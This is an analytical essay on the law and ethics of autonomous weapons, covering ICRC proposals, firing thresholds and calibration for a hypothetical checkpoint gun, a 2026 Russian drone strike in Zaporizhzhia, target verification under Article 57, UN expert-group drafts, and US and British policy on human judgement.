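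Article 36 would ban autonomous weapons that can change their own target profiles, those whose profiles people can't effectively understand and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it would require users to control the time, duration and location of each use. These duties depend on one another, because an officer can't judge how long a weapon can safely run without knowing what might match its profile in that time.

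The checkpoint gun selects targets by speed and distance, so its profile fits a father rushing a sick child to hospital as well as a bomber. Raising the minimum speed from 40 to 80 kilometres an hour would spare most of the harmless drivers, but the gun would also not fire on a bomber driving at 70.

### The Red Cross proposals of August 2026

The ICRC asked the UN expert group in August 2026 to add two rules to its draft. One would ban autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any others whose target profile represents people. The other would restrict the remaining weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships. The December 2025 draft had a similar restriction, to "military objects", but the version the group was considering in August did not.

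The case for banning autonomous weapons that target people rests largely on their inability to detect intent. In an example from the ICRC's position paper, a civilian who steals rifles from an army base to sell them keeps his protection from attack, but one who steals them for the enemy is a lawful target during the theft. A soldier who lays down his weapon to surrender may move much like one who is about to aim it. If an army used many weapons that couldn't recognise surrender or wounds, it might leave no survivors, and the law forbids fighting on that basis. The ICRC also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get hold of such weapons.

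Landmines provide a precedent. States first tried to make them safer, and a 1996 agreement required measures such as fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines stayed active. Most states decided that this wasn't enough for mines that people set off and banned those in 1997, but they did not ban anti-vehicle mines. Landmines are a good comparison for how autonomous weapons are triggered, but a weaker one for how long they remain a danger, since a mine can lie in a field for decades and a small drone runs out of power within hours.

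Several governments oppose new bans of this kind. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that it saw no convincing case for more restrictions, that these weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Russia's statement comes from an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The United States also prefers national guidelines to binding international rules, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. India wants to regulate the use and effects of autonomous weapons rather than impose a blanket ban on military AI, Outlook India reports.

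A more difficult objection is that an army barred from sending autonomous drones against soldiers in a trench can shell the trench instead, and a shell can't respond to a raised hand either. If the drones would hit fewer bystanders, a ban might lead to more civilian deaths. This argument is somewhat persuasive for an attack that lasts a few minutes on an empty stretch of front. It is weaker when drones hunt soldiers one at a time, because a soldier alone under a drone has a strong reason to surrender, and there may be nobody else there to see him do it.

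The second rule is needed because other military objectives depend on how people use them or plan to use them. A weapon searching for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over may find the same model full of fleeing families. Critics can fairly object that the rule favours fighters who travel in ordinary pickups over armies that travel in tanks, though an army could still attack the pickups with weapons that a person aims. A machine gun bolted to the back of a truck is military by nature, so a target profile might specify the gun. The rule still doesn't settle every case, since an armoured ambulance can look like a troop carrier.

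The ban on targeting people might not cover the checkpoint gun, because its profile describes a vehicle. The restriction to military objectives by nature would stop the gun from firing at the pickup by itself, whatever the driver intended, and leave the decision to the soldiers. Neither rule is in force. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, complained in August that states had not addressed weapons that target people. In November, states gave themselves two years to develop an instrument and left open whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

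### How a judgement ages

People who decide before launch have time to think. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders write an "advance control directive" for an autonomous weapon, modelled on the documents patients use to say how doctors should treat them if they can no longer decide. Before signing, the commanders would practise with the system in simulations, slowed down for weapons that act in fractions of a second and sped up for those that wait for weeks. They would remain responsible for what they had authorised.

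This would be a better way to set the gun's speed and distance limits than having one officer guess them in an afternoon. But a commander's directive, like a patient's, can fail when something happens that he didn't foresee. And unlike the patient, who accepts that risk for himself, the commander accepts it for anyone who comes down the road.

Under the ICRC's standard, users who activate a weapon must be satisfied that every strike it might make will be lawful throughout the area and period of its operation, allowing for changes they can reasonably foresee. The weapon can therefore run for less time when circumstances change quickly.

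Take a bus that an army sometimes borrows to move troops. Suppose it changes use every six hours on average, and that a change is equally likely at any moment, however long the bus has been in its present use. The chance that it has changed at least once after *t* hours is

1 − e^(−t/6)

where e is about 2.718. After one hour this comes to about 15 per cent. The bus may also have changed back, so the chance that its use now differs from what the commander saw is slightly lower, and it levels off at 50 per cent.

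| Time since someone checked | Chance of at least one change | Chance that its use is now different |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3% | 3% |
| 1 hour | 15% | 14% |
| 6 hours | 63% | 43% |
| 24 hours | 98% | 50% |

By the next day, the original observation predicts the bus's use no better than a coin toss. A commander who would accept no more than a 5 per cent chance that the bus had changed use even once would have to strike within about 18 minutes of the check. Real buses are less random than this. If the army always returns the bus at three o'clock for the school run, a check at ten to three is valid for only ten minutes, while one at nine in the morning may be valid for hours.

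Limiting a weapon to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, makes early judgements last longer because a tank remains a military vehicle. But the judgement about its surroundings can still go out of date. A tank that stood alone in a field at noon may be parked in a village street by one o'clock, or people may have come out to look at it. If a loitering drone can check for people just before it dives, that check provides more recent information than the officer had at launch. Designers can restrict the drone to using this information only to call off the attack.

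### How sure is sure enough?

Limits leave some doubtful cases over, and software that is allowed to fire needs a rule for them. Decision theory gives one. Let *p* be the probability that the driver is hostile. Firing is a mistake if he is harmless, and holding fire is a mistake if he is hostile, so

expected cost of firing = (1 − p) × cost of a wrongful attack

expected cost of holding fire = p × cost of a miss

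Firing has the lower expected cost only if

p > cost of a wrongful attack ÷ (cost of a wrongful attack + cost of a miss)

If a wrongful attack counts 19 times as much as failing to attack a valid target, the threshold for attacking is a 95 per cent probability (19 divided by 20) that the target is valid. If the two errors count equally, the threshold is 50 per cent. A ship's crew who thought failing to fire at a missile was 19 times worse than wasting an interceptor would fire at anything with more than a 5 per cent chance of being a missile.

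With a 95 per cent threshold, the gun would not fire even after three independent alarms of the kind described earlier, which together gave a probability of 88 per cent. If one driver in 100 is an attacker, reaching 95 per cent would take evidence almost 1,900 times as likely to come from an attacker as from anyone else. Speed and direction will hardly ever be that distinctive, so the gun would almost never fire autonomously at a truck.

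Any threshold for firing implies a judgment about how bad it is to kill a harmless driver compared with letting an attacker through. An engineer who sets the required probability that the driver is an attacker at 0.9, because that is a round number, has in effect decided that killing a harmless driver is nine times as bad. Commanders and ministers should make this decision openly, since they answer for the result. The families who use the road bear much of the risk and usually have no say.

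Counting lives doesn't settle how bad each mistake would be either. Suppose a bomb would kill 20 soldiers and the gun would kill only the driver. If every life counts equally, the threshold for firing falls to 1 divided by 21, or about 5 per cent. A driver who had set off a single sensor, and so had an 8 per cent chance of being an attacker, would then be a target. About 11 of every 12 such drivers the gun killed would be harmless, though the policy would save lives on average.

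The legal presumption of civilian status rules out that trade. In effect, it sets a minimum for the threshold that no weighing of harms may lower. The soldiers may still have a right to defend themselves against an imminent threat, but that right is hard to invoke against a driver who is 92 per cent likely to be harmless.

The ICRC objects to this whole approach, arguing that judgements about a person's status depend on context and that nobody can reduce them to "mathematical formulae or numerical values" for a target profile. The formula above doesn't answer this objection, since it starts from a probability that somebody must already have derived from the legal question. One way to respect the objection is to have the software hold fire below the threshold and require a person to decide whether to fire above it. A gun that fires without anyone's approval can't meet that requirement, so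 the ICRC's objection holds for such weapons.

### Calibration and handing the case back

Even a strict threshold protects harmless drivers only if the software's probabilities are right. Software is calibrated if about 95 in 100 of the drivers it scores at 95 per cent are attackers. In the earlier example, where ten sensors all reported the same driving, the software was badly calibrated and gave a probability of 98.5 per cent instead of 2.9. A gun with a 95 per cent threshold would have fired, and 33 of every 34 people it fired at would have been harmless.

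Calibration also depends on the place. Suppose the software is well calibrated in a district where one driver in 100 is an attacker, and the army moves it to a district where one in 1,000 is. The same evidence that justified a probability of 95 per cent in the first district justifies only 65 per cent in the second, but the screen will still show 95 unless somebody updates the starting odds.

Checking calibration takes many cases with known outcomes. If well-calibrated software scored 100 cases at 95 per cent, chance could easily make the number of actual attackers 92 or 98. A test of that size could not reliably distinguish this software from software that was right only 90 per cent of the time. Armies will have few cases scored that high, and will learn what the driver intended in even fewer.

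Software can also abstain, which means that it neither fires nor dismisses the case but waits or asks a person. This has a cost too, because it takes up time and attention. If a miss costs 1 unit, a wrongful attack 19 and a referral 0.25, the cheapest policy is as follows:

| Probability that the driver is hostile | Cheapest action |
|---|---|
| Below 25% | Hold fire and move on |
| 25% to 98.7% | Refer the case to a person |
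| Above 98.7% | Fire |

When the software can refer a case to a person, the threshold for firing rises from 95 to almost 99 per cent, because the software no longer has to decide the cases just above the old threshold. Most of the cases in which it used to fire now go to a person.

The rule works only if referring a case settles it. A soldier who gets the case with 6 seconds left and sees only the same score may use up that time without resolving the doubt. Designers also have to decide what the system does if nobody answers. Holding fire keeps the legal presumption in place, while firing by default reduces the soldier's role to a veto. The software must also detect cases its training did not cover, but a classifier trained without examples of hay carts may label one confidently instead of abstaining.

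### Challenges, warnings and waiting

Waiting can be more useful than asking a colleague, because the driver may provide the missing evidence. A challenge such as a light, a siren or a shouted order gives him a chance to behave in a way that a bomber probably wouldn't.

How much a challenge reveals depends on who understands it. Take the driver who has an 8 per cent chance of being an attacker. Suppose 90 per cent of attackers ignore a warning, and so do 5 per cent of harmless drivers who notice and understand it. If every driver understands the warning, an attacker is 18 times as likely as a harmless driver to keep coming, and the probability that this driver is an attacker rises to 62 per cent if he does. If half of the harmless drivers miss or misread the warning and keep coming, the probability rises only to about 13 per cent, although the soldiers see the same truck fail to stop in both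 cases.

The calculation counts the reaction to the warning as new evidence. But a driver whose brakes have failed can't stop even if he understands the warning, so his failure to stop isn't new evidence. Even 62 per cent is well short of 95 per cent.

The main benefit of a good warning is that most harmless drivers stop, which removes them from danger and leaves the soldiers with fewer cases to judge. But a bomber can also stop, then drive on when a guard walks up to the cab.

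Soldiers in Afghanistan gave many such warnings. The New York Times reported in March 2010 that American and NATO troops had killed 30 Afghans and wounded 80 in shootings at checkpoints and from convoys since the previous summer. None had turned out to be a danger to the troops, and General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the force, told his soldiers that to his knowledge "none has ever proven to be a threat". Either the soldiers fired when they thought the probability of a threat was far below 95 per cent, or they greatly overestimated that probability.

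A warning can fail because the driver doesn't know what he is approaching. On 4 March 2005, American soldiers at a temporary roadblock in Baghdad fired at a car taking a freed Italian hostage to the airport and killed Nicola Calipari, the intelligence officer who had secured her release. American investigators found that the soldiers had first used a spotlight and warning shots. Italian investigators disputed much of the American account and criticised the lack of signs marking the roadblock. At night, a driver could easily mistake a sudden light and gunfire for an ambush and speed up. The unanswered radio warnings to Iran Air Flight 655 may have failed in a similar way.

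One remedy for these failures is to put lit signs in the local language well before the barrier, so that drivers know what the light means before they see it. Another is to place the first warning farther out. At 60 kilometres an hour, a driver who needs 4 seconds to work out what is going on covers 67 metres in that time. Moving the first warning from 300 metres to 600 gives him 36 seconds instead of 18. An army could cheaply test these changes by counting how many ordinary drivers stop at each version of the sign, which is the number the calculation above depends on most.

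An autonomous gun could repeat such warnings in several languages, but a small attack drone usually has no way to challenge anyone. The laws of war require effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances don't permit it. The ICRC argues that an army isn't excused from this duty just because its autonomous weapon makes warnings impossible. If another weapon would have allowed a warning, the law may require the army to use that weapon.

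### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

The Russian drone strike of 6 July 2026 shows how these limits work when the people who set them choose the wrong target. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The public accounts, including the investigators' belief that software chose the final target, all rest on one New York Times investigation.

The evidence for that belief is uneven. The reporters photographed the wreckage of two other drones, but according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the wreckage of the one that killed the three people doesn't appear in the article. The two photographed drones had failed to explode in earlier attacks, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*.

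| Conclusion | Evidence for it | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The drones carried computers able to run AI software | Reporters photographed the modules in two drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the device was its Jetson Orin | Neither was the drone that killed the three people |
| Nobody was steering | Ukrainian investigators found no antennas for an operator's signals, and none of the group of about six drones was transmitting | A drone on a programmed route would also be silent |
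| Software chose the final target | Ukrainian experts read unencrypted code that they say listed the objects the system had learned to attack | The code shows what the software could do, and not what it did on that flight |
| The target was a set of propane tanks | The software had reportedly learned to recognise them, and the station had some | The drone hit a building nearby, so the point of impact doesn't confirm it |

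The code is the strongest of the four pieces of evidence. Terrain images on the same module would have helped the drone navigate, but a drone that only had to reach a fixed point wouldn't need to recognise propane tanks. The pattern also fits earlier Russian weapons. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes intercepted V2U drones that had onboard computers but no equipment for an operator's signals, and in that case observers had also seen the drones select targets independently. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, said that if the findings are confirmed, the July strike would be the first documented case of its kind to kill civilians. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) also presents the conclusion as something experts believe.

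If the investigators are right, the drone was already under fairly tight limits. Its operators had chosen one gas station, a small area. The software had control only at the end of the flight, and the drone could attack only once. The basis for the decision to attack the station also can't have changed much during the flight, since people buy fuel there every day.

The operators had not set the two limits that mattered, on the type of target and the presence of civilians, in a way that protected anyone. Propane tanks at a gas station are civilian objects unless the enemy is using them for military purposes, and no published account reports such use. A higher confidence threshold would have made no difference, because the software could correctly identify a propane tank with 99 per cent confidence. The attack also didn't depend on anybody's intent. The three victims weren't mistaken for fighters,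 and the software had apparently not been trained to recognise people.

The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone also missed, failing to get round a building near the station and exploding there. How well an area limit protects civilians depends on the weapon's accuracy, so a planner has to keep civilians out of a wider circle than the target itself.

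The ICRC's proposal to limit autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature would have prohibited this attack if software chose the tanks. Its proposed ban on targeting people would not have applied. If an operator had entered the tanks' position before launch, the drone would not have been an autonomous weapon and neither proposal would have covered it, but the ordinary ban on attacking civilian objects would still have applied. To enforce the new rule, an investigator would have to show whether software or an operator chose the tanks, using data from a computer that may have been destroyed in the explosion.

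## What law and official policy require of the human

Someone in the Russian forces had a legal duty to check that the propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia were a military target, whether software or an operator chose them. This duty, which lawyers call target verification, comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that they may lawfully attack the target. It applies to every kind of weapon, so it doesn't depend on the outcome of the talks on autonomous weapons.

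The word "feasible" limits the duty. Britain and several other states take it to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, allowing for humanitarian and military considerations. The UN tribunal lawyers who reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign called the obligation high but not absolute, and thought a commander must set up an effective way to gather and evaluate intelligence about targets. The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

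At Minab, no one checked recent satellite images of the school. A large command could staff such checks even for a thousand targets in a day, so it is hard to call this one unfeasible, especially since the commanders chose when to begin the campaign.

### Four parts of verification

In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) divides verification into four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding how the law classifies the target, and individuating the target, which means determining the specific person or object the weapon will hit. At the checkpoint, the guard's report that he searched the truck is information. Its reliability depends on whether he searched carefully and whether it was the same truck. Someone then has to decide whether the driver's conduct makes him a lawful target, and make sure the gun is pointing at his pickup rather than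 the one behind it.

A large headquarters spreads this work over many steps. Under NATO doctrine, as Sari describes it, staff put a possible target on a candidate list, check the accuracy and age of the intelligence about it, and review whether it is a lawful military objective before they approve it. The unit that fires must still obtain "positive identification", meaning reasonable certainty that its target is a valid military objective. When a target appears unexpectedly, people make the same checks faster and in less detail.

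An autonomous weapon takes over only the last few steps of targeting. Sari thinks no weapon now in the field could perform all the steps, partly because judging a source's credibility depends on context that software handles poorly. The most frequently cited exception is the Turkish Kargu-2 drone. A UN panel reported its use against retreating forces in Libya in March 2020 and credited it with a "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari points out that even if the panel was right, its account does not establish that the drone checked any intelligence or validated a target.

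How people and machines share the four elements depends on the weapon. Sari examines this through two configurations modelled on real systems. Of the weapons he discusses, a missile fired at one known radar is a simple case because people can verify the radar before launch. The Israeli Harpy is a harder case because it flies to an area, searches for radar signals, compares them with a library of hostile ones and attacks a match without human approval. The table applies his four elements to the Harpy and the checkpoint gun.

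| Element | Harpy hunting for radars | Checkpoint gun firing by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Staff collect examples of radar signals before launch, and the weapon listens for them in flight | The officer learns about the road in the afternoon, and the radar and camera watch it at night |
| Assessing reliability | Staff judge whether the signal library is accurate and current | Engineers test the sensors, but nobody questions a particular reading that night |
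| Legal classification | People decide in advance that any radar of that type is a military objective | The officer decides in advance that anyone who drives this way is an attacker |
| Individuation | The weapon picks the radar | The gun picks the truck |

The legal classification is much sounder for the Harpy than when it is based on a driver's speed, which does not settle his legal status. A military radar's type normally settles its status, so people can classify the radar before they know which one the weapon will find.

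### Whether verification can end at activation

According to Sari, the ICRC holds that the user of an autonomous weapon must complete verification before launching it. Sari argues that this is impossible because the duty concerns the actual person or object that the weapon will attack, and when software selects the target, nobody knows at launch which one that will be. The user can verify a category of targets in advance, but cannot fulfil the duty until the weapon has found a particular member of that category.

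If the user can't finish verifying the target at launch, the proportionality assessment has to continue after launch too. The law forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. That comparison makes sense only for a lawful target, so the user has to verify the target first.

Part of the dispute may turn on what counts as one attack. If a drone's whole mission is a single attack, its user might verify the mission as a whole. If each strike is a separate attack, each needs its own verification. The difference grows with the number of strikes. Suppose that an object matching the target profile is a lawful target 97 per cent of the time and that errors are independent. The chance that ten strikes are all lawful is

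0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74

or 74 per cent. For a user to be 95 per cent sure of all ten, the profile would have to be right about 99.5 per cent of the time. The ICRC wants users to be satisfied about every strike the weapon might make, so its standard gets stricter as the mission gets longer.

Sari's reading fits the article better, since no one can verify a target before it has been found. But it means that someone must complete verification after launch. Article 57 places that duty on people, and no person can perform it once jamming has cut the link to a drone. If the drone performs it instead, software may make part of a legal assessment, which the ICRC says armies may never delegate to a machine. The ICRC's reading avoids this problem because a user who can't complete verification in advance may not launch.

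The two readings lead to nearly the same conduct for a Harpy. People classify the type of radar beforehand, and the weapon only has to recognise one, which sensors do fairly well. With the checkpoint gun, one driver's conduct still has to be judged. Sari shows that the officer could not have made that judgement in the afternoon, but that does not mean the gun can make it at night.

### Calling off an attack

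Article 57 also requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack already under way if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. A pilot, a gunner or a supervisor with a stop button may also have this duty, because this part of the article does not refer specifically to planners.

On 12 April 1999 a NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia just as a passenger train reached it. The first guided bomb hit the train. The crew then aimed a second bomb at the bridge and hit the train again, and at least ten people died. The tribunal's reviewers found that the person guiding the first bomb had failed to recognise the train in the very short time available. They recommended no investigation, though they disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless with the second bomb, which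 someone had a real chance to hold back.

When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the duty to cancel extends only to people with the authority and practical possibility to do so. This is sensible for a gunner who has already fired, but it also means that an army could reduce the duty by buying weapons that nobody can recall. The main legal safeguard against this is another part of Article 57, which requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons. So an army that could have used a drone with an abort option may have to justify using one without it.

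Whether verification is still open matters a good deal for a supervisor who can't tell what a driver intends. The duty to cancel arises when a reason to cancel becomes apparent, and none has become apparent to him. If verification ended when the officer switched on the gun, the cancellation rule alone would not clearly oblige the supervisor to stop the attack. If Sari is right and verification continues, the supervisor must still presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, so doubt is enough reason to stop. Sari's reading therefore suits a veto system better than the ICRC's does, although the ICRC would hardly accept that a supervisor may ignore his doubts.

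### What the UN experts agreed

The UN expert group's report of September 2026 sets out elements for a possible future agreement and is not itself binding. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a first draft dated 7 July and a revised draft dated 3 September, the day before adoption. Delegations made substantial changes between the two drafts. The July draft had three provisions that bear most directly on human judgement.

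| Subject, with its number in the July draft | July draft | By the time of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of the weapon (32) | A ban on using these weapons where people can't anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires | Paragraph 32 was still among the provisions worded as "must" on the last day, according to Türkiye |
| The human role (36) | "Human judgement and control", with four groups of measures | "Control and human judgment", with measures for exercising it but no reference to ethical considerations |
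| Understanding the weapon (39) | Weapons had to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | Those four terms are gone, but people must be able to understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects |

The July wording comes from the ICRC's August working paper. The fullest accounts of the outcome are the chair's presentation to a United Nations preparatory meeting the following week and Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. The final version also drops references to design and development, although the people who set thresholds and write target profiles do much of their work then.

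The removal of "explainable" matters to a soldier who sees "hostile, 0.93" on his screen, because a duty to explain the system's operation might have helped him find out which sensors contributed to the score. The new wording may require only that somebody, perhaps an engineer at the manufacturer, can understand how the weapon behaves. The chair said he made the change because it is possible to ensure that people can understand something, but difficult to ensure that they actually do.

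Delegates spent much of the last week on the order of the words "control" and "human judgment". Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged them to attach "human" to both words. Israel objected that "human judgment and control", as a single phrase, suggested that someone must control the weapon continuously. It argued that people can exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Greece accepted the new order because the rest of the text made clear that humans exercise the control. These exchanges appear in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session.

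Delegates also disagreed about when people must be able to act on their judgement. One proposal would have required people to keep that ability "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that this contradicted the idea of autonomy and couldn't work in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Canada thought control could be direct or indirect and come before or during an attack. Bangladesh worried that indirect control might become "merely remote or procedural", and that phrases such as "can limit" would make safeguards optional.

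The ICRC took a position between these. It told the meeting that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require them to control the weapon directly. This distinction is useful for a ship's gun, whose crew can't steer each burst but can decide whether any aircraft nearby might be friendly. It helps less at the checkpoint, because the gun kills whoever is in the truck, and the officer can limit that effect only by deciding which drivers the gun may fire at.

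The measures Human Rights Watch found in the draft were oversight by a responsible chain of command, limits on things such as target type, area and time, a rule that only humans may change the weapon's target and mission parameters, and the ability to deactivate it. None of them mentions the target's intent. Intent matters only through the general requirement to comply with the law of armed conflict, under which a civilian's status depends on his conduct and its context. The report therefore requires a judgement about intent wherever Article 57 already did, and gives no further guidance on how to make one. It also leaves out the ICRC's two proposed bans, which would have kept autonomous weapons out of most cases that need such a judgement.

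Even the general requirement may add little to existing law. Just before the report was adopted, Türkiye said for the record that "control and human judgment" sets no legal standard beyond existing law and does not require constant direct control at every phase, according to another United Nations transcript. It also read the rule on mission parameters as allowing a weapon to act on its own within limits a person had already authorised. On that reading, any of three arrangements could satisfy the report: approval before each attack, a veto, or limits set before launch.

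### Sensors as part of the weapon

The report describes an autonomous weapon as weapons and technological components "operating together", which could extend the definition to sensors elsewhere in a network. In his post on EJIL: Talk!, Sari adds that the definition depends on what a system can do. Read literally, the definition may cover a camera or an analysis program merely because it could feed information to an autonomous weapon.

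The chair confirmed part of this before adoption. He said the test is what a system can do, and that the group had considered and rejected proposals based on a system's purpose or main function. He also made the same distinction as the American directive. A system falls outside the definition if the people planning the attack have picked out a particular target or group, but not if they have only named a class of targets.

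A wide definition could create more legal review work for states. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review the legality of new weapons before they use them. Sari thinks equipment that is not itself a weapon or means of warfare might also need this review if it could contribute to an autonomous weapon's targeting. An army could spend years reviewing cameras and databases that never contribute to an attack, and would have to decide whether a software update to any of them required another review.

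A narrow definition, however, could leave out the component that causes the error. Maven, the software used in the Iran campaign, does not fire weapons, so the Minab attack was not autonomous. But if an army connected a similar database to autonomous weapons, reviewers who tested only the weapons would miss a record that listed a school as a naval base. A sensible compromise would cover any component that can change which target the weapon attacks, including the database but not the weather station.

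The phrase "a human being operating the system" is also harder to apply to a network. The drone's operator, the analyst who linked a phone call to a white pickup and the technician who maintains the classifier may work in three different places, and each may have intervened without knowing enough to judge the target. A clerk who kept the database running would hardly count as the human operator whose involvement makes a weapon non-autonomous.

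### Two more years of talks

The expert group's report went to the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which met in Geneva in November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

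The parties compromised on a mandate to "develop" an agreement because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", as the conference's president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. During its two-year mandate, the group may also recommend a legal form for the instrument, such as a binding protocol, according to Anews.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to a UN General Assembly committee resolution in October, in which 163 states called for negotiations. Before the conference, Austria had argued that another mandate only to discuss the subject would not resolve the remaining disagreements. China wanted a mandate that everyone could accept.

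The opponents are isolated, as the figures of 100 and 163 show, but that doesn't bring a treaty much closer in a forum that needs consensus. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as states did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which the United States and Russia never joined. A treaty without the countries that build many of these weapons would still bind its members and might make other countries reluctant to use the weapons openly. For the next two years, though, soldiers' rules will come from existing law and their own governments.

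### The American standard

Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". American officials told the UN group in 2018 that the appropriate level can vary with the weapon, the kind of fighting and even the function within one weapon. People may exercise this judgement when they decide where, when and why to use the weapon, and the directive does not require anyone to approve each shot.

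The directive also requires that weapons undergo realistic testing and that operators be able to understand the controls. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy defense secretary can waive these reviews for urgent military need. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must break off or request further instructions.

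These are useful controls on a weapon that strays or malfunctions. But the last rule refers to the intentions of the people using the weapon, and the directive sets no separate test for judging the intentions of the person in front of it. Some supervised weapons that protect occupied bases against sudden attacks are exempt from senior review. The checkpoint gun might qualify, but only if the approaching truck is an attack, and the soldier doesn't know whether it is.

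The targeting doctrine of April 2026 loosens the language further with its definition of "human in the loop". An officer who initiates actions by switching on the checkpoint gun in the afternoon could meet that definition without ever seeing the truck. The doctrine does not abandon human judgement, since it warns against relying too much on AI. But "human in the loop" once meant that a person approved each attack, and it can now describe a much earlier decision, so anyone who hears an official use the phrase has to ask which decision is meant.

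The presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update to the directive by 28 September, but the update was still not public late that month. It could keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and still change a great deal, for instance by widening the exemptions from senior review. It could also make the standard more useful by requiring programme managers to state in writing who judges a target's status, when, and with what information.

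### The British debate

For years the British Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", meaning the commander's intent. No existing weapon could do that, so Britain could say it had no autonomous weapons while its ships carried Phalanx guns with an automatic mode. According to Sari, British delegates told the UN group in 2018 that Phalanx can detect targets using parameters set by its controller but can't both detect and select them by its own reasoning. The American definition is broader because it doesn't depend on what the weapon understands.

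In 2022 the government adopted a different test, promising "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A House of Lords committee examined the policy the following year. Its report, *Proceed with Caution*, recommended that the government adopt a workable definition of autonomous weapons and ensure human control throughout their life. The government declined to adopt a definition. It had some reason to decline, since the UN group argued for years over whether "select" includes "identify". But without a definition, Parliament can't easily tell which weapons the promise covers.

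At the UN talks in September 2026, Britain supported "control and human judgment" and argued that control over the weapon itself is only one part of how armed forces comply with the law, along with training, testing, orders and limits on use. The British delegate said that focusing on one moment in a weapon's life could miss an important category of control. The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 support her point, because tighter classification criteria and better training might have saved aircraft that a crew with a minute to decide did not save.

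Her argument is weaker when the missing information exists only at the moment of attack. Even with more testing or training, the officer could not have known in the afternoon that this driver's brakes were going to fail. Britain's approach can still deal with such a case by keeping the gun from firing at vehicles, or by having it wait for a person who knows more. The phrase "context-appropriate" allows either solution, but it would also allow a minister to decide that a speed limit in software is enough human involvement.

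### Tracking, tracing and command

"Meaningful human control" has been a rallying phrase since the British group Article 36 began using it in 2013. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group said during the 2025 consultations that such terms are an "overarching shorthand" and that more specific obligations have to give them substance. There are two theories of what the shorthand means.

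The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out the first in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They start from an account of moral responsibility in which a person controls an action if it responds to reasons and comes from the person's own decision-making process. They turn this into two conditions for a machine and the people around it. Under the tracking condition, the whole system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in the system's design or use must understand what it can do and accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for the result.

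Neither condition requires a person to pull the trigger. A well-designed weapon might satisfy both without anyone steering it. Having a soldier press a button whenever a light comes on may not be enough to satisfy either condition.

Suppose the relevant reason is that the army should kill drivers only if they are attacking. A gun that fired at everyone who failed to slow down would track that reason only loosely, because many harmless drivers also fail to slow down. Adding a supervisor who can't tell attackers from harmless drivers would not improve that tracking, because the gun would still fire at the same people.

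Whether the gun fires by default matters, though. Suppose it needs the soldier's approval and he has orders to refuse when unsure. He knows no more about the driver than he would with a veto, but the system now responds to another important reason, which is that people shouldn't kill someone whose status they doubt. It still wouldn't track the army's reason for having the gun, because it would let most bombers through. The theory explains this conflict clearly but doesn't specify how closely a system has to track each reason, or which should take priority.

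Under the tracing condition, the soldier is a poor candidate for responsibility because, with 6 seconds and a score he can't check, he hardly understands what the system can do in this case. The officer who chose the speed limit had an afternoon to think about it, and the commander who approved a veto instead of an approval button had longer. They are better candidates if they knew that drivers with bad brakes would match the profile. The danger is that an army will name someone on a form as the responsible person without giving them the time or test results needed to understand the weapon.

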